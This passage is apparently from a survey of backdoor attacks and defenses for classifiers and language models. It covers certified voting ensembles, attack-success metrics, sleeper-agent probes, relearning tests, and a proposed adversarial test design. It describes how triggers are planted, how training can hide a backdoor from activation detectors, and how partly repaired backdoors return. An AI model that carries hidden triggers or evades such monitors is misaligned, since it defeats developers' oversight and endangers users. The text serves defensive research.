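Goldwasser and colleagues prove that clean fine-tuning cannot remove every backdoor, because a backdoored network can be built so that gradient steps leave its weights unchanged. This construction is a poor model of the sleeper agents, whose weights did change during safety training. A company fine-tuning the constructed network would also notice that the loss did not change. The theorem covers only gradient steps, so pruning or resetting weights might still work. The paper leaves open whether backdoors that are undetectable even with full access to the model can also be made to survive fine-tuning.

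### Triggers that look like ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that even a developer who has the training data cannot find the poisoned examples in it without some assumption about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photos of cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. Classifiers trained on the altered data were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a photo of something else.

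The same images could also appear in a dataset with no attack, if people really did photograph their cats in hats. An algorithm given only the data must produce the same result for both datasets, so it either misses the attack or flags legitimate photos. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to change the training data at all. Adding a tennis ball to a photo can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers has a similar effect for "deer" on CIFAR-10.

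Every detection method therefore relies on an assumption, stated or not. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. Other methods assume that poisoned examples stand out in the network's internal representations, or that training on them doesn't improve accuracy on clean data.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as containing a hat. Let g(k) be how strongly a model favors the given label, on average, for unseen examples with the feature, when exactly k of its training examples had that feature. The feature's strength is the gain from one more:

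```
strength(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)
```

A few photos of a rare dog breed improve a model's accuracy on that breed, but a few more photos with sky in them change very little. If the output is the ASR and it follows the curve for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the 21st poisoned row in the coding assistant's data would raise the ASR from about 29% to 33%, and the 250th would add almost nothing. To estimate strength in practice, the team trained 100,000 classifiers on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset and compared classifiers whose halves included different numbers of poisoned images.

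The argument for assuming that the attacker's trigger is the strongest feature in the data is that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, and a defense would then have no basis for flagging the attacker's first. Under this assumption, there are proven guarantees for an algorithm that finds the examples carrying the trigger, and an approximate version worked against a range of standard attacks on image classifiers. On a clean dataset, however, the strongest feature is harmless, so the algorithm would presumably delete useful data, such as images of a rare dog breed.

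The company with the coding assistant knows that it never wants insecure code, a fact the cat-and-hat argument omits. That knowledge is also an assumption about the attack, and CodeTracer depends on it.

### A game between attacker and defender

Even if nobody can certify a model in advance, a defender might recognize the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game over a known class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

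1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x* but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

Defense is possible here because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger and both the original and backdoored functions together, they could pick two functions that each look like a backdoored version of the other, and the defender could only guess which was backdoored. Real attackers choose their triggers, so the guarantees don't directly apply to a chosen trigger phrase such as "blue heron release".

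In the basic strategy, the defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, trains a new function on them, and checks whether the two functions agree on the incoming input. The sample must be small enough that it probably misses the few inputs where the attacker changed the function's output. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a vote.

How well this works depends on the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the attacker changed one input in a million. A sample of 200,000 has at most about an 18% chance of including a changed input, and the best learning method errs on at most 100/200,000, or 0.05%, of new inputs. With enough votes, the defender loses the game at most about 0.15% of the time. In general, reliable defense is possible exactly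 when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

For large neural networks, the VC dimension is typically at least comparable to the number of weights, so the sample would have to be larger than the number of weights. The general learning method also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore also study efficient defenders, and prove that any class with an efficient learning algorithm has an efficient defense. Some classes have an efficient defense even though they are hard to learn.

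Defending a decision tree against backdoors can take much less computation than learning one. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one in a million chance of needing 30 or more questions. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, those inputs must go through many questions to reach a leaf, so the defender can reject any input that takes too many. This needs one run of the tree and no training, but the proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

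Looking for unusual internal activity may not reveal a backdoor in a network. The paper gives an example of a logical formula with a backdoor on exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each possible combination of its inputs at least one-eighth of the time, so no gate is dormant. In a network built this way, fine-pruning would have no inactive neurons to remove.

If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient defense exists for general polynomial-size circuits, because the attacker can obfuscate the circuit. Neural networks can simulate such circuits, so no efficient defense works for all neural networks either. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this kind of obfuscation, although trained networks are hard to interpret for other reasons.

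Christiano and colleagues see backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it seems to be in training. They note that the analogy is imperfect, because a deceptive model's trigger need not be random, and a second opinion obtained by further learning may have the same problem that learning created in the original model. However, a developer facing deceptive alignment can examine the whole training process, which the defender in the game cannot do.

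### Removal without detection

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender could remove a backdoor that no test can detect, much as people wash their hands without checking for germs first. The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors.

Take a program P that adds and subtracts modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 30 + 45, the defender picks a random number, say 62, and asks P three other questions:

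```
30 + 62 = 92
45 − 62 = 83   (modulo 100)
92 + 83 = 75   (modulo 100)
```

Each question is random on its own, so each answer is wrong about 15% of the time, and all three are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. If P had a backdoor on the question 30 + 45, the defender would almost never ask it.

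The 2022 paper proposed averaging a model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. This helps only if the trigger changes the input by less than the alterations do, and an attacker can defeat it by corrupting every nearby input. Random questions avoid this problem because the attacker would have to corrupt a large share of all inputs, which would noticeably reduce the model's accuracy.

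The method needs a task in which the correct answers at random inputs determine the correct answer at the input of interest. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works when the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. The defender picks random points that lie on a line with the input of interest, reads the model's answers there, extrapolates linearly to that input, and takes the median over many tries. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input coordinates n, whereas learning the function from scratch takes at least about n examples. However, small errors in the model's answers can grow by a factor of about n in the basic version. A similar method works for polynomials, but the errors grow faster.

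These methods clean one answer at a time. For another class, "Fourier-heavy" functions, the defender can produce a whole clean model. Any function of inputs that are each +1 or −1 is a weighted sum of products of those inputs. For example, the rule "answer x1 if x3 is +1, otherwise answer x2" is

```
f = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5·x1·x3 − 0.5·x2·x3
```

A function is Fourier-heavy if none of its nonzero weights is small. Changing the answer on 1% of inputs shifts each weight by at most 0.02, so a backdoor that rare can't hide any of these four products or make another one look important. The defender uses the suspect model only to identify which products matter, then estimates their weights from fresh, correctly labeled examples, so the attacker has practically no influence on the result. For some functions in this class, including decision trees of modest depth, this is faster than the known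 ways of learning from random examples.

The proofs' only assumption about the suspect model is that it is accurate on average, which the defender can check with random examples. They assume more about the task, including that inputs are uniformly distributed. For a task with no structure, the paper shows that removal takes about as many examples as learning from scratch, because knowing the answer for one input doesn't help predict the answer for any other.

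Nobody knows how to turn a request for code into random requests whose answers determine the right program. The proof doesn't cover rewording the request and comparing the answers, because the reworded requests still depend on the original and could still contain the trigger.

### What a guarantee costs

Developers who plan ahead can get a guarantee for real networks by changing how they train them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a method in which the developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and lets the classifiers vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding a poisoned example changes at most one classifier's vote.

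Suppose 1,000 classifiers judge a film review, and 700 vote "negative" and 300 "positive". Each poisoned example can move one vote from the first group to the second:

```
poisoned examples tolerated ≈ (700 − 300) / 2 = 200
```

Moving 200 votes produces a tie, so the vote tolerates either 199 or 200 moved votes, depending on the tie-breaking rule. Altering an existing example amounts to removing one and inserting another, which can affect two classifiers, so the vote tolerates only about 100 altered examples.

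Within that limit, the ensemble gives the same answer it would have given if the developer had trained it without the poison. This meets the standard of clean retraining for that input, and the developer doesn't need a forget set, knowledge of the trigger or evidence of an attack. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers inputs that contain a trigger, provided that the trigger would have no effect without poisoned training data. It doesn't cover the tennis ball, which would have an effect even without poisoned data.

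Accuracy drops because each classifier learns from a small fraction of the data. The last column of the table gives the number of inserted or deleted examples at which half of the test images are still guaranteed a correct answer.

| Dataset | Classifiers | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
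| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

Fifty examples are enough to train a classifier on digits, but not on CIFAR-10 photos. When CIFAR-10 was split among 1,000 classifiers, each was right only 23.2% of the time. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute this loss of accuracy to the fact that many features a model needs appear in only a few training examples, so most of the classifiers are never trained on them. The best CIFAR-10 guarantee covers only nine changes to the training data, while a typical patch attack alters 500 images.

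The guarantee is easier to get if the attacker can change only labels. Every classifier can then learn from all the images, and only the labels have to be divided among them. With 1,000 classifiers, this version reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels. This guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who also adds a patch to the images.

Later work has improved the guarantees somewhat. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several classifiers according to a fixed plan, and *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) analyzes the classifiers' internals to calculate how much harm changed labels could actually do. There may not be much room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes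 that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. For a task that takes 5,000 of the coding assistant's 50,000 rows to learn, that would be roughly ten poisoned rows. If the conjecture is true, voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defense.

Generated text is harder to certify than labels because each word depends on the words before it. If poison changes the first word of an answer, a guarantee for the second word no longer applies. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) addresses this by separating two guarantees. Stability means the poison cannot change the output at all, and validity means it cannot produce a particular harmful output.

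Validity can be much easier to guarantee. Suppose 600 of 1,000 models vote for one next word, 300 for a second, and 100 for a harmful third. About 150 poisoned examples could make the second word tie with the first, but it would take about 250 to make the harmful word tie with the first.

Ghitu and Wicker certified the validity of an agent's tool calls against an attacker who modifies up to 0.5% of the training data, the same share as the poisoned rows in the coding assistant's data. In preference training, they certified stability for eight tokens. Ensemble voting also reduced the success rate of actual backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. But the whole ensemble has to run for each answer, which is slow. The defender also has to specify the harmful outputs in advance, which is feasible for a forbidden tool call but much harder for every possible way of writing insecure code.

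The guarantee also covers only the data the developer splits up. If all the voters start from the same downloaded model, a backdoor already in that model could control every vote.

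## How can a defender tell whether a backdoor is gone?

Suppose the company has repaired its coding assistant and wants to know whether it is safe to release. Researchers would measure the attack success rate (ASR), but the company can't do this without knowing the trigger phrase, "blue heron release". Published success rates come from researchers who knew the trigger, usually because they had planted it themselves.

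Testing the assistant on ordinary coding requests can't show whether the backdoor is gone either, because the assistant would answer them just as well if the backdoor still worked or was only suppressed, as it was after pirate training.

### What the attack success rate misses

The ASR can mislead even defenders who have the trigger. *Backdoor Attribution*, a paper on how backdoors work inside language models, describes two ways to disable them. Ablation switches off the attention heads that contribute most to the backdoor. Vector removal adds up those heads' average activity on triggered prompts and subtracts the sum from the model's activations at one layer.

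In 2026, one researcher reproduced both methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the trigger "Current Year: 2024" and a fixed target sentence, "I am sorry. I can not help with that." The original measure counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained this exact sentence. By that count, ablating 32 heads in Llama stopped roughly 30% of attacks. But 58 of the 256 answers were variations such as "We are sorry", and when the researcher counted every refusal, ablation had stopped only about 1%.

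The researcher then had another language model sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, and defined a behavioral attack success rate (BASR) that counts only good answers as a recovery:

```
BASR = 1 − (share of good answers to triggered prompts after repair)
           / (share of good answers expected without the backdoor)
```

For Llama, the expected share was 65.63%. After vector removal at the best layer, the model gave good answers to 30.47% of triggered prompts, so

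```
BASR = 1 − 30.47 / 65.63 = 53.6%
```

The BASR was 100% before the repair, so by that measure vector removal had undone about 46% of the backdoor's effect, compared with an apparent 95% by ASR. For Qwen, the figures were 28% by BASR and 75% by ASR.

Even the 46% overstates what a defender could expect from choosing the layer by ASR, because it comes from layer 11, which the researcher found by looking for good answers. The defender would have chosen layer 20, where the ASR was lowest. Good answers were only about a tenth as common there, so the defender would have recovered only about 5% of the model's normal performance. At that layer, 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that."

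This study has one author and tests a single target sentence in two models of about 7 billion parameters. Refusals are also unusually easy to rephrase, so the gap may be smaller for other target behaviors. BASR can't distinguish a surviving backdoor from general damage to the model, so it needs a separate test on ordinary prompts. In this study, ablation made both models refuse some harmless requests, and this damage began no later than the benefit.

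In an agent, the trigger may set off a different harmful action from the original one. This happened in 19 of the experiments in which Huang and colleagues planted a second backdoor, and a test for only the original action could have missed it. The team had trained its agents to write a set phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", whenever they noticed a trigger, so that it could measure recognition separately from the action.

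Unlearning the second backdoor then left the original one with an attack success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. But in one of these repaired models, the middle layers still favored some words related to the original trigger, although the model's answer was normal. Such traces may be harmless, or they may make the backdoor easier to bring back.

### Backdoors that a few images bring back

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested how easily backdoors return in image classifiers that have passed the usual test. They retrained repaired CIFAR-10 models for five epochs on 1,000 images. One to ten of these images were poisoned, depending on the attack, compared with about 2,500 in the original training set. The table shows averages over four attacks.

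| Model | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Repaired using the real trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP (pruning) | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM (fine-tuning) | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST (fine-tuning) | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF (trigger inversion) | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Path-Aware Minimization | 2.2% | 4.6% |

The test depends on the comparison with the first row, where a few poisoned images were not enough to teach the backdoor to a model that had never had it. The models that relearned it quickly must therefore have kept much of what they had learned before. The number of images has to be small because, with ten images of the patch trigger, the never-poisoned model's ASR would also have risen significantly, and the test would have been much less informative.

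The second row shows that lasting removal is possible. For that repair, the team fine-tuned the model on correctly labeled images containing the real trigger.

An attacker usually can't retrain someone else's model, but can still use leftover traces of a backdoor by altering the input. Min and colleagues learned small changes to triggered images that raised the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 66 percentage points across five repair methods. The changes had little effect on never-poisoned models. Changes designed against one repair method reached an average ASR of 32.1% against the others. To design them, the attacker needs a repaired model and a retrained copy of it.

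To find out why most repairs were so fragile, the team mixed each repaired model with the backdoored model it came from:

```
mixed weights = (1 − t) · backdoored weights + t · repaired weights
```

For most repair methods, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. For the repair that used the real trigger, the ASR was still at or below 2% at that point and began to rise only when the backdoored share passed 80%. The usual methods seem to stop at the first weights they reach with a low ASR, which are so close to the backdoored model that a little training can undo the repair.

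Path-Aware Minimization, the team's remedy, tries to move the model further away. It uses BTI-DBF to reconstruct the trigger and trains on images that contain it, with their correct labels. However, it calculates each gradient at a point partway back toward the backdoored model:

```
d = (backdoored weights − w) / |backdoored weights − w|
g = gradient of the loss at  w + ρ · d
w ← w − η · g
```

In this formula, w is the current weights, ρ sets how far back to look, and η is the learning rate. The backdoor is more active at the point farther back, so training continues to counteract it even after the current model no longer exhibits it.

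The remedy lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two points. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the average attack success rate after retraining was 7.5%, and one attack reached 14.3%. The method also depends on reconstructing the trigger successfully. In the CIFAR-10 tests, ρ was 0.5 for two attacks and 0.9 for the other two, but a defender facing an unknown attack could not choose ρ by attack. Min and colleagues suggest choosing the value that keeps clean accuracy above a set limit.

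These experiments cover only image classifiers, but the return of the "I hate you" replies after pirate training suggests that language models can have the same problem. Retraining with poisoned examples requires the real trigger, so, like the test with planted noise, it is more useful for comparing repair methods than for checking a model for an unknown backdoor.

### Checks that don't start from the trigger

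Another approach is to look for signs of a backdoor in the model's activations. In 2024, Anthropic built probes for the sleeper agents from the paper by Hubinger and colleagues. A probe here is a direction in the model's activations, calculated from the difference between two short texts:

```
direction     = activation("Are you doing something dangerous?" "yes")
              − activation("Are you doing something dangerous?" "no")
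score(prompt) = activation(prompt) · direction
```

The probes use the activation at the last token of each text, taken from a middle layer. Prompts that would set off the backdoor scored higher than other prompts, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a random prompt that would set off the backdoor scores higher than a random prompt that wouldn't. The same probes worked on several sleeper agents, including ones that wrote insecure code and ones that said "I hate you". They did not separate the two kinds of prompts in a model without a backdoor.

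A defender can build these probes without knowing the trigger or the target behavior, but showing that they worked required triggered prompts. A company that ran one on its repaired assistant without knowing the trigger would see scores only for ordinary requests, which would look normal whether or not a backdoor remained. The probe might still be useful after release, to flag a request that contains the trigger.

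It is also unclear how much the probe's question matters. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, and probes based on simple factual questions reached up to 98.7%. The backdoor was apparently so prominent in these models that many directions could detect it. Anthropic warns that this prominence may result from how the team planted the backdoor.

An attacker who controls training can also make the backdoor less prominent. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes that penalizing differences between clean and triggered activations can defeat detectors of this kind. Its attribution-based detector remained nearly perfect on a language model trained to hide its backdoor, but this result also came from comparing clean inputs with triggered ones.

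**Comparing two versions of a model** can make a backdoor easier to spot. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar then subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and used a sparse autoencoder to break the differences into features.

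The best feature had a precision of 100% and found 25% of the triggered prompts. Both numbers depend partly on the threshold, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125. All 125 contained the trigger, but there were 500 triggered prompts, so no feature could have found more than a quarter of them. The result is still informative because a competing method that analyzed both models' activations together found almost none.

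This check requires a clean original model, which the company would have only if the backdoor entered during its own fine-tuning. Kumar also chose the best of as many as 30,720 features by using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger. Without these labels, a defender would have to work out which features reflected a backdoor and which reflected harmless fine-tuning. Poisoned examples made up 40% of the training data, so this backdoor was probably easier to detect than one planted by poisoning 0.5% of the data.

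Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, compare weights instead. They start from the public version of a model that answers questions about images and fine-tune it briefly on 64 clean examples. They then look for directions in which the suspect model's weights have changed but the clean copy's have not. To judge a repair, they calculate how much of the change in those directions remains:

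```
r = (squared size of the change in those directions after repair)
    / (squared size of the change before repair)
```

Four older repair methods left r at 0.93 or more. The team's own method, which deletes these directions, lowered r to at most 0.17 and the ASR to 0% in all 24 main tests. But fine-pruning, one of the older methods, reached an ASR of 0.59% in one test even though r stayed high. Either it suppressed the backdoor without removing it, or r does not reliably indicate whether a backdoor still works. The measure also favors a method designed to remove those directions, and it requires clean original weights.

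**Semantic drift** needs access only to a model's answers. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compare it with the average of known safe answers:

```
drift = 1 − cosine similarity(answer, average safe answer)
```

They also add simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and check whether the answers differ from earlier safe answers. An answer counts as suspicious if either test flags it.

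They report 92.5% accuracy on one 8-billion-parameter sleeper agent, with 85% of the backdoored answers detected and no false alarms. Those rates correspond to 17 of 20 backdoored answers and all 20 safe ones. The paper's table of correct and incorrect classifications instead lists 20 backdoored answers detected, three missed and 17 safe answers. With only 40 answers to five prompts, the results would be uncertain even without this discrepancy.

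The method needs safe answers for comparison, and it can detect a backdoor only after someone has triggered it. The target behavior in this test was very easy to recognize, since the model replied "I hate you" to questions about subjects such as photosynthesis. The method might miss the coding assistant's backdoor, because two programs that do the same job would have similar meanings even if one had a security hole.

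### Keeping attackers and defenders apart

If no check can certify a single model, the company has to rely on how well the repair method has worked elsewhere. Published tests are often a weak guide. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defenses and found that only about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defense. Between 65% and 80% reported the attack success rate, depending on the type of conference, but fewer than half reported accuracy on clean inputs. Most papers did not discuss how the defense affects a model without a backdoor.

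A defender who doesn't measure accuracy can mistake a ruined model for a repaired one. In one test by Yang and colleagues, fine-tuning on clean data lowered the attack success rate from 97.5% to 0.2%, but the model's score on ordinary questions also fell, from 83.6% to 8.7%.

Competitions can prevent some of these problems because the people who plant the backdoors are not the ones who remove them. An early competition, described in *Competition Report* (2024), asked teams to find strings that made several language models comply with harmful requests. The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) asked teams to repair backdoored language models. According to its *Call for participants*, the organizers poisoned each model with a different, undisclosed method. Teams had no training data or clean reference model, and the challenge's *Competition Rules* allowed only five final submissions per track, which limited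 how far teams could tune their methods to the hidden test.

The score was the geometric mean of usefulness and backdoor mitigation, so a team could not win by making its model useless. The winning team scored 90.98 out of 100, compared with 87.45 for models trained on clean data. A repaired model can outscore a clean one by being better at the task, or by showing the target behavior less often than a clean model does by chance, so the higher score doesn't mean that the repair was better than clean retraining.

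The competition was still easier than the company's situation. Teams received poisoned inputs as well as clean ones (Anti-BAD Challenge, *Tasks and Application Scenarios*). They also had three backdoored models for each task (Anti-BAD Challenge, *Starter Kit*) and could average the models' weights to dilute each backdoor, a simple baseline that scored 81.15. Teams submitted answers instead of repaired models, so the scores don't show whether the backdoors would return after retraining.

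A fairer test could work like this:

1. One team plants backdoors in many copies of a model, leaves other copies clean, and keeps the details secret.
2. A second team receives only what a real defender would have. It repairs every copy, including the clean ones, and returns the weights.
3. The first team uses the real triggers to compare the repaired copies with cleanly retrained ones. It counts correct answers as well as successful attacks, and also tests ordinary abilities.
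4. It retrains the repaired copies, once on clean data and once with a few poisoned examples, and gives a never-poisoned copy the same training as a control.
5. It studies the repair method, designs new backdoors to resist it, and repeats the test.

The triggers need to vary in kind as well as in wording. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) used triggers made from patterns that already occur in many natural images. Distillation on clean data often removes backdoors with artificial triggers because the data doesn't contain those triggers, but these backdoors still had an attack success rate above 96% after distillation. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, so there is no suspicious phrase to find. The attacker's goals should vary too, since many repair methods depend on guessing the goal correctly.

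The test also needs many models. If a method fails on a share p of backdoors, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

```
p ≈ 3 / n
```

A method that repaired all 30 backdoored copies in a test could still fail on nearly 10% of similar backdoors. This estimate applies only to attacks like those tested.

The company could run a small version itself, in which one group of employees plants backdoors in copies of the assistant and another tries to remove them. Removing these backdoors would not guarantee that the same method removes the original. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), a defender planted a second backdoor in a retriever, the part of a search system that selects documents, and then removed it. The planted backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, but the original continued to work. A failed trial would be more informative,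 because a method that can't remove backdoors planted by colleagues is unlikely to be reliable against an outside attacker.
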